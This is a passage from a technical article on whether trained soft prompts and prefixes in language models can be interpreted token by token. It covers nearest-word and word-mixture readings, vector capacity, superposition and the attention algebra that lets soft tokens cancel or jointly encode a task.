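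They attribute these differences to depth. The soft prompt enters before the first layer, and each later layer can amplify a small difference in the input, so even vectors near the same word may have very different effects. The results for larger models fit this explanation. But the larger versions of GPT-2 also have longer embeddings, so each soft token can move in more directions without changing its nearest word. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of depth.

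### Existence and typicality

Every wayward prompt in these experiments started at the chosen text, and the added term kept it close to that text. The experiments prove that such prompts exist, but they don't measure how often ordinary training produces them.

The words nearest to an ordinary soft prompt usually seem to be nonsense rather than a misleading instruction. Patel and colleagues describe the nearest words of soft prompts as gibberish, and report that using them as a written prompt loses all of the improvement. "London" and the musical symbol are equally poor guides to what a token means, but nobody would mistake them for an instruction. A plausible but wrong text is most likely when training starts from a written instruction, as it did for some of Janusko and colleagues' prompts.

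A single soft prompt that does something other than what its nearest words describe is enough to show that nearest words can't certify what a prompt does. A prompt whose nearest words are "judge the film" may still do something else.

The failure of the nearest-word reading doesn't refute the idea that each soft token has a meaning. We can write a wayward token as the embedding of its nearest word plus an offset learned in training. The chosen text was irrelevant to the task, so the prompt's success must depend on the offsets. The nearest-word reading ignores them, but another method might be able to read them, and each offset could have a clear function of its own. Khashabi and colleagues did not test tokens separately, so their results leave open whether the tokens' effects are local, separable or stable.

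The experiments are also old, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Kongsomjit and colleagues still relied on Khashabi's and Bailey's findings in 2026 when they rejected nearest words as a way to translate soft prompts. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with chosen texts on a language model from 2025 or 2026. The trend across GPT-2 sizes suggests that it would work at least as well on a newer model, but the largest GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters, so this is a long extrapolation.

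The closest thing to a replication uses models that handle images. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) trained 4,800 embeddings to make three such models generate, detect or classify 40 visual concepts. Each embedding started from an anchor word and could move only a limited distance from it. One ended up closest to "cat" but made Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draw a vase. Letting the embeddings move further improved performance on the trained task only up to a distance at which the anchor was still the nearest word. Anchors unrelated to the concept worked about as well as related ones.

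These embeddings also started at their anchors, so this study has the same limitation as the original, but it does show that waywardness also occurs outside GPT-2 and text classification. Trabucco and colleagues also found that the offsets were specific to the anchor word and to the model. An offset that produces a vase next to "cat" may not produce one next to another word, so each offset has to be interpreted together with its anchor word.

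## Does one soft token hold one meaning or many?

A single word may describe a soft token badly because the token does several things at once. Ju and colleagues based their word mixtures on what they call the Combination Hypothesis: for every soft token, some weighted mixture of word embeddings lies at least as close to it as its nearest word does. With $s$ for the soft token, $E_w$ for the embedding of word $w$ and $r_w$ for that word's weight, the reading is

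$$s \approx \sum_w r_w E_w$$

As stated, the hypothesis can't be false, because a mixture that gives the nearest word a weight of 1 and every other word a weight of 0 is as close to the soft token as the nearest word is. This is true for any vector, including a random one. The method is therefore useful only if the particular mixtures it finds are informative about the tokens.

### Mixtures that work

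Ju and colleagues trained three soft tokens for BERT-base, an older Google model that fills in blanks. The tokens went around the blank, which the model had to fill with an answer such as "great" or "terrible". To find the weights for each token, the researchers minimised a loss with two main parts, which in simplified form is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_w r_w E_w - s \Big\rVert + \gamma \sum_w r_w D_w$$

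The first part is the distance between the mixture and the soft token. In the second part, $D_w$ measures how much the model's answers with word $w$ as the prompt differ from its answers with the soft prompt. The weight γ, which balances the two parts, is 0.09.

The table shows percentage accuracy for prompts trained on 100 examples per class. The first three tasks have two possible answers and AGNews has four.

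| Task | Soft prompt | Its nearest words | Its mixtures | Mixtures trained directly on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 78.4 | 49.9 | 75.2 | 76.6 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 71.5 | 50.1 | 66.8 | 78.2 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 78.1 | 50.1 | 69.7 | 77.7 |
| AGNews (topics of news articles) | 86.5 | 49.6 | 74.2 | 85.0 |

The nearest words did no better than guessing on the three review tasks, while the mixtures kept most of the soft prompt's accuracy. This is weaker evidence for the mixture view than it seems, because the mixtures were hardly any closer to the soft tokens. On SST-2, their average squared distance was 0.0025, compared with 0.0026 for the nearest words. Most of the recovered accuracy probably comes from the second part of the loss, which selects words that already make the model answer in the right way.

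The last column supports the same conclusion. It shows mixtures that Ju and colleagues trained from scratch to do the task, with no soft prompt to interpret, and these did better than the interpretations on every task. Useful mixtures of words are evidently easy to find, so a mixture can work well without being a good description of a given soft token.

Their transfer experiment is better evidence. They applied the weights found for BERT-base to the embedding tables of three other models. On SST-2, the transferred mixtures scored between 69.6% and 74.6%, while the transferred nearest words scored about 50%. The words in the mixtures must therefore contain information that other models can use. But the mixtures would also transfer if the method had simply picked good words for judging reviews, whether or not the soft token contained them. On IMDB, the transferred mixtures scored between 72.5%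 and 80.2% on the same three models, but random prompts already scored between 61.7% and 76.5%.

### Many recipes for one vector

The mixture that produces a soft token is also not unique. In the earlier three-word vocabulary, "good" is at (0.5, 0.5), "film" is at (2.5, 1) and "very" is at (6, 0). If a soft token is at (4, 1), every row below adds up to exactly that vector.

| Weight of "good" | Weight of "film" | Weight of "very" | Total, ignoring signs |
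|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.875 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| −2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

We could read this token as "very good", as "very film", or as twice "film" minus twice "good". Infinitely many other readings are possible, because three unknown weights have to satisfy only two equations.

BERT-base has 30,522 vocabulary tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. The weights in an exact mixture have to satisfy 768 equations with 30,522 unknowns, so they can change in at least 29,754 independent directions without changing the sum. Ju and colleagues make the same point, and they narrowed the choice of weights in three ways.

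They required the weights to be positive, because negative ones are hard to interpret. In the example, this removes the last row but leaves infinitely many others. They also penalised the total weight so that a few words would dominate. This penalty would pick the third row, "film" and "very", but for a reason that has nothing to do with meaning. The embedding of "film" is longer than that of "good", so a smaller weight is enough to reach the same point.

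Finally, they restricted the vocabulary to the 1,500 most frequent tokens in the task's own dataset, reasoning that the important words should occur there. This still leaves more unknowns than equations. It also makes the readings look better than they are, because many frequent words in film reviews are about films, so "drama" and "quality" may turn up in a reading of almost any vector. One could check this by reading a random vector, or a prompt for sorting news, with the film-review vocabulary and seeing how much film content appears.

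The ambiguity appeared when Ju and colleagues tried to recover known words. When the vector was the embedding of "exactly", their method gave that word less than 1% of the weight and gave "completely" more than 20%. For "drama", it gave more weight to "film". These substitutes are close enough in meaning that a reader would lose little. The results were worse for the news prompt, whose heaviest words included "Free", "than", "future" and "should", although the mixtures sorted news with 74% accuracy. Ju and colleagues suggest that the words the prompt uses are crowded together in the embedding space, so irrelevant words can take the place of relevant ones.

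Even a unique mixture would describe the token only if the model treats a sum of embeddings as several words at once. Ju and colleagues defend this by noting that a linear layer applied to two vectors joined end to end gives a sum of two terms. But such a layer multiplies each vector by a different matrix, and attention isn't linear. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) and *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) raise similar doubts about "soft thinking", in which a model reasons with probability-weighted mixtures of word embeddings instead of single words.

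### Concepts instead of words

*Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification* (Chen, Li and He, 2024) objects to word mixtures on the grounds that a list of words is too fragmentary to explain anything. It instead uses sentences, which it calls concepts, such as "Profiles of athletes and their journeys to success."

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes candidate sentences for each class in response to requests such as "describe what a positive review looks like".
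2. An algorithm selects a varied and representative set of these sentences.
3. A text encoder turns each selected sentence into a vector.
4. Training adjusts both the concept vectors and their weights until they can replace the soft prompt.

They approximate the soft prompt $P$ by a product $CQ$, where $P$ has one column for each soft token, $C$ has one column for each concept, and $Q$ contains the weight of each concept in each token. The approximation works nearly as well as the original prompt. With all the SST-2 training data, BERT-large scored 91.0% with a one-token prompt and 90.7% with its concept version. With ten soft tokens, the scores were 90.9% and 88.3%.

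Chen and colleagues also prove that a suitable $C$ and $Q$ always exist, but this guarantees very little because they can choose both. Suppose that the prompt has a single soft token $s$, and pick any weights $q_1, q_2, \dots$ that aren't all zero. If we set the concept vectors to

$$c_j = \frac{q_j}{q_1^2+q_2^2+\cdots}\, s$$

then $q_1c_1+q_2c_2+\cdots$ is exactly $s$. Any list of weights can therefore reproduce the token perfectly, whatever sentences we attach to them. In practice, the concept vectors start from encoded sentences and may stay close to them. But the training loss only rewards correct answers and agreement with the original prompt's answers. It has no term that keeps a concept vector near its sentence, or the product near the soft prompt.

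The table $Q$ could in principle tell us which concepts belong to the second soft token and which to the third. Chen and colleagues don't use it in this way. To choose the concepts for an explanation, they add up each concept's weights over all the soft tokens:

$$\text{score}_j=\sum_i Q_{j,i}$$

A concept with a weight of 3 in one token and 0 in another gets the same score as a concept with a weight of 1.5 in both. The reported concepts therefore apply to the whole prompt and are not evidence that any one token has its own meaning.

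The explanations also depend on the text the model is classifying. For a sports article, the method draws its candidates from sentences written for the sports class. An article about Michael Phelps winning a gold medal got "Live coverage and updates of ongoing sporting events", which is plausible, but mostly because all the candidates were written for that class. The method is less reliable at matching an article to the right sentence within a class. A story about rising oil prices got "Breaking news on mergers and acquisitions" as its top concept.

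### When one token is enough

When a prompt has only one soft token, there is no question of which token a meaning belongs to. Lester and colleagues found that T5-XXL did well with a single soft token, while most smaller T5 models needed more. They had removed task names from the inputs, so the model could not recognise a task by its label. They suggest that a larger model needs less of a signal to produce the right behaviour.

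Small models can also manage with one soft token if the rest of the input indicates the task. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, BERT-large, which has only 335 million weights, reached 91% on SST-2 with one soft token. But each review was followed by the written words "The feeling of the review is", then the soft token and the blank, so the written words already specified what to judge.

Even a simple classification task has several parts, such as what to judge, which answers are allowed and what form they should take. In a one-token prompt, one vector has to supply whatever the model can't work out from the input. A phrase such as "judge the sentiment and answer great or terrible" may sum this up, but there is no reason to expect that a single word would.

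### How much fits into one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, looked for the upper limit. They used prompt tuning, but they trained each vector to make the model reproduce one particular text. A simple calculation limits how long the text can be. If the vector has $d$ numbers of $b$ bits each and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the longest text in which every token is equally unpredictable has a length of at most

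$$L \le \frac{d\,b}{\log_2 V}$$

A vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 × 16 bits, and each token takes about 17 bits, so one vector could in theory hold roughly 3,860 tokens. In practice, one trained vector was enough to reproduce 1,568-token passages from books. It also worked for fan fiction published after the model's training, which the model could not have memorised. For strings of random words, the limit was 792 tokens.

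The random strings are shorter because the model can't predict any of their words from the context, whereas it can predict much of a natural passage. The vector's capacity, measured by how much it reduced the model's uncertainty, was within about 7% for all three kinds of text. So the limit depends on how much text the vector has to supply that the model can't predict, and the number of words matters only indirectly. More vectors hold more text, though not quite in proportion: Llama 3.2 1B could reproduce 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16.

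These figures need a correction, although the original claim about capacity was roughly right. Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted 99% of its tokens, but they gave the model the correct preceding text before each prediction. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) let the model continue from its own output instead, and accuracy on texts of 1,568 tokens fell from 99.96% to 40%. The errors were concentrated in the first two tokens, and one early mistake makes the rest of the output wrong. When the researchers lengthened the text one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at each step, Llama 3.1 8B still reproduced 1,438 tokens on average.

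It is much less clear that such a vector carries the text's meaning. Tarasov and colleagues put a trained vector in front of the passage it encoded and tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could choose the right continuation from four options. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 62% to 41%, whereas a good summary should have raised accuracy or at least left it unchanged. On a test that required the model to write its answers, replacing the passage with the vector brought accuracy to almost zero, while adding a random vector did little harm. They conclude that these vectors steer the model into producing the text without encoding its content in a form the model can use for anything else.

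How much a vector holds also depends on the model that reads it. When Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first layer of Qwen3-8B and briefly retrained what was left, the model could reproduce 119 tokens from one vector. The number rose to 625 with eight layers and 774 with all 36. The later layers help reconstruct the text, so a method that examines only the vector and the embedding table will miss much of what the model can produce from that vector.

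A further result from Kuratov and colleagues counts against reading these vectors as mixtures. When they trained several vectors for the same text from different random starts, the vectors were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. That could just mean that many different vectors can encode the same text, but they also found errors along every line they examined between two working vectors. If each vector were a sum of the text's content and some harmless filler, a point halfway between two of them should also contain the content. So at least in these extreme cases, the vectors aren't simple sums of content and filler.

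An ordinary soft prompt probably uses little of this capacity. A task description is a few dozen words at most, and training rewards good answers on many inputs instead of one exact text. But the experiments show that a single soft token can hold the content of more than ten words.

### What two vectors do together and alone

Kuratov's model generates text one token at a time, adding each new token to the input. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) had a model generate the whole text in a single pass. They trained two vectors, *e* and *m*, and gave the model one copy of *e* followed by enough copies of *m* to fill the length of the text. The model had to predict a different token of the text at each position. With Llama 3.1 8B, this worked for texts of up to 724 tokens.

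When the input consisted only of copies of a single vector, *e*, Llama 3.2 1B got every one-token text right, but accuracy was 45% for two tokens, 17% for four and 1% for 256. Mezentsev and Oseledets suspect that one of the two vectors carries the information and the other has a structural function, perhaps as an "attention sink", a token that the model attends to regardless of its content.

The failure of one vector has a simpler explanation. Llama models use position only to compute attention weights. If all the input vectors are identical, any weighted average of them is the same vector, so every position has the same hidden vector in every layer. The model then predicts the same token everywhere, so it can get at most one token right in a text of two different tokens. With *e* in front, the share of attention that goes to *e* can vary by position, which lets the predictions differ. *On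 the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov, 2026) found that attention to *e* is usually strongest at early positions and then declines, which fits this account. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how much a single vector can hold. In Kuratov's experiments one vector is enough, because the model's own output makes the positions different.

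To find out which vector contains the text, Mezentsev and Oseledets made 256 texts share one of the two vectors and trained the other separately for each text. The best of ten attempts per text reached 99% accuracy when the texts shared *e* and nearly 100% when they shared *m*. The average attempt reached 86% and 83%, respectively. Either vector can therefore hold everything that distinguishes one text from another. Which one does so depends on how the researchers set up the training, so we couldn't label one vector "content" and the other "structure" in advance.

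When both vectors are free to vary, their roles are harder to determine. Bondarenko and colleagues trained pairs for many sentences and their paraphrases, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The *m* vectors of paraphrases formed clearer clusters than the *e* vectors, which suggests that *m* carries more of the meaning. They think *e* may carry more of the grammar. This evidence is mostly visual, and they leave measurements to future work. They also mention that *e* may simply vary more between equally good solutions.

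### Superposition

Research on superposition offers one explanation of how a vector can contain many things. In superposition, a vector stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Each feature has its own direction, and the vector is the sum of the directions of the features that are present, each multiplied by its strength. At most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another in 768 dimensions, so if there are more features, some directions must overlap. Measuring one feature then also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks store more features than they have dimensions, despite this interference, when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present.

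In the smallest case, two features share one dimension. Suppose feature A makes a number positive and feature B makes it negative. If they rarely occur together, we can tell which is present from the sign and how strong it is from the size. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that recovering the features depends on how we read the number. A method that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both features almost perfectly if they are rare enough. Any method that can only multiply and add leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained. The number of features a vector holds therefore depends on how we read it and how much error we accept.

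Ordinary words seem to work in a similar way. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) found that the embedding of a word with several senses is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses. The paper approximately recovered these vectors with sparse coding, which looks for a set of directions such that each embedding is approximately a combination of only a few of them. It used about 2,000 directions, each described by a group of related words. So a vector can have several meanings and still be readable if we have the right directions.

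Sparse coding leaves less room for arbitrary answers than fitting a separate word mixture to each soft token, because the same directions have to explain thousands of embeddings. But a five-token prompt provides only five vectors, far too few to learn directions from. Researchers could train thousands of soft prompts for one model, or borrow directions learned from its ordinary hidden vectors. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes learning such directions from the hidden vectors of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. However, soft tokens often lie far from ordinary embeddings, so borrowed directions may fit them badly. Soft tokens may also combine many features that rarely occur together in text, and interference between features would then be at its worst.

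A good score wouldn't answer the question either. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn such directions from data. Versions whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Word mixtures can also reproduce a prompt's accuracy without showing what the prompt contains.

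A one-token prompt can't spread its task across several soft tokens, but it may still be unreadable, because its vector may combine many features that no short phrase covers. So if nobody can interpret the tokens of a 20-token prompt one at a time, the task may be spread across them, or each token may combine many features by itself. A single vector can hold so much, at least in large models, that lack of space is unlikely to be why a task is spread out. If this does happen, the more probable cause is how training adjusts the vectors together and how attention combines them.

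## How can several tokens carry a task together?

Attention is the only operation in a language model that moves information between positions. The feed-forward network in each layer processes every position separately. So if several soft tokens carry a task together, attention has to combine them in some layer. For a single attention step, a short formula gives the exact result.

### One attention head

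Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which work side by side with different learned weights. A head turns the vector at each position into three shorter vectors. The query determines which other positions this one takes information from, the key determines which queries the position matches, and the value is the information it supplies. To compare a query $q$ with a key $k$, the head multiplies them number by number and adds up the products, which gives $q \cdot k$. The score is $e^{q \cdot k}$, and the head's output is the average of the values, weighted by their scores. (Real models also divide $q \cdot k$ by a constant, which makes no difference here.)

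Take an input word with query $q$, and let $k_j$ and $v_j$ be the keys and values of the input words it can attend to. Without a soft prompt, the output is

$$h = \frac{1}{C}\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}\, v_j, \qquad C=\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}$$

Now put $p$ soft tokens in front, with keys $\kappa_i$ and values $u_i$. Both sums get longer:

$$h' = \frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j} v_j + \sum_i e^{q\cdot \kappa_i} u_i}{C+S}, \qquad S=\sum_i e^{q\cdot \kappa_i}$$

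The first sum in the numerator is $C$ times the old output $h$. If we write λ for $S/(C+S)$ and $a_i$ for $e^{q\cdot\kappa_i}/S$, this becomes

$$h' = (1-\lambda)\,h + \lambda \sum_i a_i u_i$$

The number λ is the share of the word's attention that goes to the soft prompt, and the weights $a_i$, which add up to 1, divide this share among the soft tokens. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derived the formula for prefix tuning and noted that prompt tuning changes the heads of the first layer in a similar way. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) derives it for prompt tuning as well. In prompt tuning, the formula is only one part of the result, because the soft tokens also produce outputs that the next layer uses.

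For any one query, the soft prompt affects the head only through its total score $S$ and its average value $\sum_i a_i u_i$. A single token with that score and that value would have the same effect as a hundred soft tokens. So we can't infer from the head's output for one word how the prompt's content is divided among its tokens.

### What adds up

Each term in the numerator depends on one soft token and the query, but the tokens affect each other through the denominator. Suppose the input words have a total score of 6 and soft tokens A and B have a score of 2 each. A then gets 2/10 of the attention, or 20%. Without B, it would get 2/8, or 25%, so A's influence depends on B even though A's vector is the same in both cases.

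The shared softmax denominator couples the soft tokens only mildly. In the first layer, the soft prompt doesn't affect the queries of the input words. If we know each soft token's score and value for a query, we can calculate the head's output for any subset of the soft tokens with a fixed rule, though not by simple addition. If language models had only one layer and no feed-forward network, this coupling would be a poor reason to doubt that each soft token has its own meaning.

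Competition for attention may still matter when there are many competitors. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) studies cartridges, which are trained sets of keys and values that stand in for a long document. According to *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), mixing 20 separately trained cartridges reduced accuracy to 26.0% on questions with five options, where random guessing would average 20%. When each cartridge was trained with material from other sources present, accuracy was 77.8%.

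If every cartridge had the same total score as the input words, the relevant one would get half of the attention when it was alone and 1/21 when it was one of 20. Training could prevent this by giving each cartridge keys that match only relevant queries. But Diaz (2025), in *Learned Structure in Cartridges*, found that cartridges for different tasks can share keys with little loss of performance, and that most of the learned content is in the values. Keys that work for any task may do little to direct a query to the right cartridge. The relevant cartridge's smaller share of attention can't be the whole explanation, because the irrelevant cartridges also add their own values to the output. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) proposes separating the prefix from attention, which would end the competition for attention.

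### Two tokens that cancel

The next two examples are illustrations and don't come from trained soft prompts. In the first, soft tokens A and B have equal keys, so each gets half of the prompt's attention whatever the query is. A's value is (1, 5) and B's is (1, −5). Their contribution is

$$\lambda\left[\tfrac12(1,5)+\tfrac12(1,-5)\right]=\lambda\,(1,0)$$

Suppose the first coordinate makes the model judge sentiment, and the second makes it write formally when positive and informally when negative. The prompt as a whole makes the model judge sentiment and has no effect on formality. Someone who examined the tokens one at a time would describe A as "very formal" and B as "very informal", and sentiment would look like a minor feature of both.

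The combined effect of these tokens is still close to the sum of their separate effects. In a hypothetical example, the input words have a total score of 2 and an output of (0, 0), and each soft token has a score of 1.

| Soft tokens present | λ | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | (0.33, 1.67) |
| B | 1/3 | (0.33, −1.67) |
| A and B | 1/2 | (0.50, 0) |

Adding the first two outputs gives (0.67, 0), which has the right direction and is only slightly too large. The mistake comes from summarising each token by its largest feature before adding. Cancellation is therefore a much bigger problem for methods that give each token a short label than for methods that keep the whole vector.

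For the cancellation to be exact, the difference between the tokens must not affect their keys. If the tokens are $c+d$ and $c-d$, their keys are equal when the head's key matrix maps $d$ to zero. One head of BERT-base makes keys of 64 numbers from vectors of 768, so at least 704 independent directions leave its keys unchanged. The keys of all 12 heads in a layer have 768 numbers in total, which normally leaves no direction that affects none of them. The condition is easier to meet for a whole layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where groups of heads share keys. The layer's keys have 1,024 numbers in total and its vectors have 4,096, so at least 3,072 independent directions affect none of the keys.

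Llama models also rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, so even two identical soft tokens get slightly different scores. If A's score is 10% higher than B's, the second coordinate is about a quarter as large as the first instead of zero, and it varies from word to word because the scores depend on the query.

Other parts of the model undo the cancellation too. Another head has its own key and value matrices, and its keys may differ between A and B. The feed-forward network is a more serious obstacle because it processes the two soft tokens separately, and a common step there replaces negative numbers with zero. If this happened to the two values, (1, 5) would stay the same and (1, −5) would become (1, 0). Their average would then be (1, 2.5), so a feature that had no effect on the words in the first layer could dominate in the second. Attention between soft tokens also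 breaks the symmetry, since in a GPT-type model B can attend to A but not the reverse.

Exact cancellation throughout a model is thus unlikely, but partial cancellation in longer prompts is much more plausible. Suppose 100 soft tokens get equal attention, and each value vector is the sum of a shared part of size 1 and a random part of size 5. Averaging preserves the shared part but shrinks the random part by a factor of about √100, from 5 to 0.5. Each token would look like noise, but the average would consist mostly of the shared part. Prompts initialized with random values start with plenty of this noise, and removing it would do little to lower the training loss if it already cancels.

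### Two signs and one task

With cancellation, each token still carries part of the task. The second example is a hypothetical set of four prompts for grading chatbot replies. Each prompt has two soft tokens, and each token can be positive or negative. The product of the two signs determines what the model grades, so you can't learn anything about the task from one token alone.

| Token A | Token B | Product | Task |
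|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | toxicity |
| + | − | − | bias |
| − | + | − | bias |
| − | − | + | toxicity |

If we know only the sign of A or only the sign of B, both tasks are equally likely. The two signs together determine the task. A probe trained on A alone, using many such prompts, would get 50% accuracy however good it was.

A language model could carry out this computation easily. Let $a$ and $b$ be +1 or −1. With equal keys, attention gives their average, $m=(a+b)/2$, which is 1 or −1 if the signs agree and 0 if they don't. A feed-forward network can compute the absolute value $|m|$ by adding the positive part of $m$ to the positive part of $-m$. Then

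$$ab = 2|m|-1$$

So one head and a very small network are enough. (λ rescales $m$, but the network can allow for that if λ doesn't vary much.)

In this family, the tokens are neither local nor separable. Changing A from positive to negative switches the task from toxicity to bias if B is positive, and from bias to toxicity if B is negative. The average effect of this change is zero, even though it switches the task in every prompt. Unlike in the cancellation example, keeping A's full vector doesn't help.

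Ordinary prompt tuning produces one prompt per task, so a family like this would appear only if someone trained many prompts for the same model. One run for toxicity could then end with two positive tokens and another with two negative ones, and both prompts would work equally well. A prompt in which A alone selects the task could have the same loss.

Tokens can also share a task in less extreme ways, without any special construction. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with a random bias. They then looked for a prefix that would make the model predict the flips of a coin that comes up heads 20% of the time. After $n$ flips with $k$ heads, the ideal predictor expects heads with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$, so six flips with one head give 2/8, or 25%.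 Each flip has a plain meaning, heads or tails, and the 25% comes from combining all six by a fixed rule.

Six trained soft tokens did better than every possible sequence of six real flips and reached the best achievable performance. But when the target was a coin equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, no prefix made the model predict optimally. Genewein and colleagues attribute this to how the model treats evidence, since a prefix that acts like observed flips tends to concentrate its expectations on one bias. Evidence doesn't explain everything soft tokens do, though, because they also made a transformer with random weights, which had learned nothing about coins, predict fairly well.

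### From layer to layer

The formula also applies to later layers, but the keys and values of the soft tokens then come from hidden vectors. In a GPT-type model with the soft prompt in front, the hidden vector at the $i$-th soft token's position after layer $\ell$ is

$$s_i^{(\ell)} = F_{i,\ell}(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_i)$$

where the function $F_{i,\ell}$ depends only on the frozen model. The first soft token can attend only to itself, so its hidden vectors belong to it alone at every depth. But what we might call the fifth token's value in the tenth layer can change when the second token changes.

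In T5's encoder, soft tokens also attend to the input words. Their hidden vectors therefore change with the input, and the first soft token has no special status.

The original soft token can remain a large part of its vector after mixing, because each layer adds its results to the existing vector instead of replacing it. How much the tokens mix has to be measured, and there is little evidence. *All You Need is One* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) averaged attention over all the encoder's heads and layers in T5-Base with ten soft tokens. The soft tokens attended mainly to one another and little to the input words that mattered most to the other words.

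This attention pattern is weaker evidence of mixing than it first appears, because Liu and colleagues used deep prompt tuning. This relative of prefix tuning inserts new trained vectors at every layer and discards the outputs of the old ones, so anything the soft tokens gathered from one another was lost before it could affect the answer. Training also didn't optimize this attention, so the pattern may be a by-product. The same measurement would be more informative in ordinary prompt tuning, where the model keeps these outputs.

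*Efficient and Effective Prompt Tuning via Prompt Decomposition and Compressed Outer Product* (2025) reports, by contrast, that soft tokens become widely dispersed during training and lack semantic interactions with one another. Its method adds such interactions, and improved T5-11B's performance by 5.59% over ordinary prompt tuning. This gain may mean that ordinary training leaves useful combinations of tokens unused. But dispersion is weak evidence about interaction, because it measures the distances between vectors rather than how the model combines them. In the sign example, A and B jointly determine the task even when they are exact opposites.

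Later layers can also multiply the contributions of different tokens. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out how one soft token in the first layer affects attention in the second, in a simplified model without feed-forward networks. Let μ be the soft token's value, $\alpha_i$ the share of attention it gets from word $i$, and $t_i$ the output for that word without the soft token. The second layer combines its query and key weights into a matrix $H$. The quantity $q \cdot k$ for words $i$ and $j$ is then

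$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^\top H\mu+\alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^\top H\mu+\alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j+(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j$$

The last term is the original one, scaled down. The second and third terms each depend on the content of one word, which limits how the soft token can change which words attend to which.

If two soft tokens with values $u_A$ and $u_B$ get equal attention, μ becomes their average, and the first term contains

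$$\mu^\top H\mu=\tfrac14\left(u_A^\top Hu_A+u_A^\top Hu_B+u_B^\top Hu_A+u_B^\top Hu_B\right)$$

Each of the two middle products depends on both tokens. They are the same kind of quantity as the product of signs, and they appear after only two attention steps. They may contribute little to a trained prompt's effect, but a method that interprets each soft token separately cannot represent them.

### How prefix tuning differs

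Because prefix tuning trains the vectors at every layer, the positions of a prefix never mix with one another. The formula from He and colleagues applies at each layer with fixed $\kappa_i$ and $u_i$, and the value that the fifth position supplies in the tenth layer belongs to that position. But each position has a separate set of numbers for every layer, so a researcher who asked what the fifth prefix token means might need dozens of answers, one for each layer.

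Prefix tokens can still act jointly, because their contributions combine in the hidden vectors of the input words. The products in the last formula arise in those vectors, so they also occur with prefixes.

Petrov and colleagues point out that any soft prompt can be rewritten as a prefix by computing the hidden vectors at the soft tokens' positions and using them as the trained vectors of each layer. Most prefixes can't be rewritten as soft prompts, because no set of input vectors produces them. Any limit that holds for all prefixes therefore also holds for soft prompts placed before the input.

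### What a prefix can and cannot change

A prefix cannot change the relative attention among input words within the same layer, because it multiplies all of their weights by the same factor, $1-\lambda$. If 60% of a word's attention goes to "river" and 30% to "bank", and a prefix takes half of the total, the shares fall to 30% and 15%, and "river" still gets twice as much. Petrov and colleagues confirmed this in the first layer of LLaMA. A single prefix token pulls the output towards one fixed vector, and the input affects only how strongly. With $p$ tokens the added vector can vary, but it is always a weighted average of the same $p$ vectors.

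Petrov and colleagues trained very small transformers to test these limits in practice. One, with a single attention head, had learned to sort digits into ascending order. After all its weights were retrained, it sorted them into descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a one-token prefix instead, it got 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

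Another model had learned four tasks: sorting digits in either direction, and adding one or two to every digit. It was given no indication of which task to do, so it chose at random. A prefix trained for any one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. Petrov and colleagues think the model worked out all four answers in parallel and the prefix selected one. With a ten-token prefix, a deeper model with the same training reached 93% accuracy on sorting and then adding one, a combination absent from that training. With a prefix of the same length, it reached only 1% on counting how often each digit occurs, which required a new skill. A shortage of trainable numbers doesn't fully explain this failure, because in a four-layer model LoRA learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with as many trainable numbers got 0%.

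These are toy models, and Petrov and colleagues caution that large models may have learned far more complex behaviour that a prompt could bring out. But if a prompt mostly selects among existing skills, it may not need several tokens. A single well-chosen direction could be enough to select one of four tasks. That fits the good results from one-token prompts, and it means the theory gives no general reason why a task must be spread across several tokens.

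Soft prompts can do more in principle, but the theorems that show this usually concern models designed for the purpose. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which one soft token can specify any assignment of output tokens to input tokens. The soft token contains one number for each vocabulary token, and the model looks up the right one. In LLaMA-7B, a real language model, they found at least 46,812 different ten-token outputs by varying one soft token, compared with 24,426 by trying all 32,000 vocabulary tokens.

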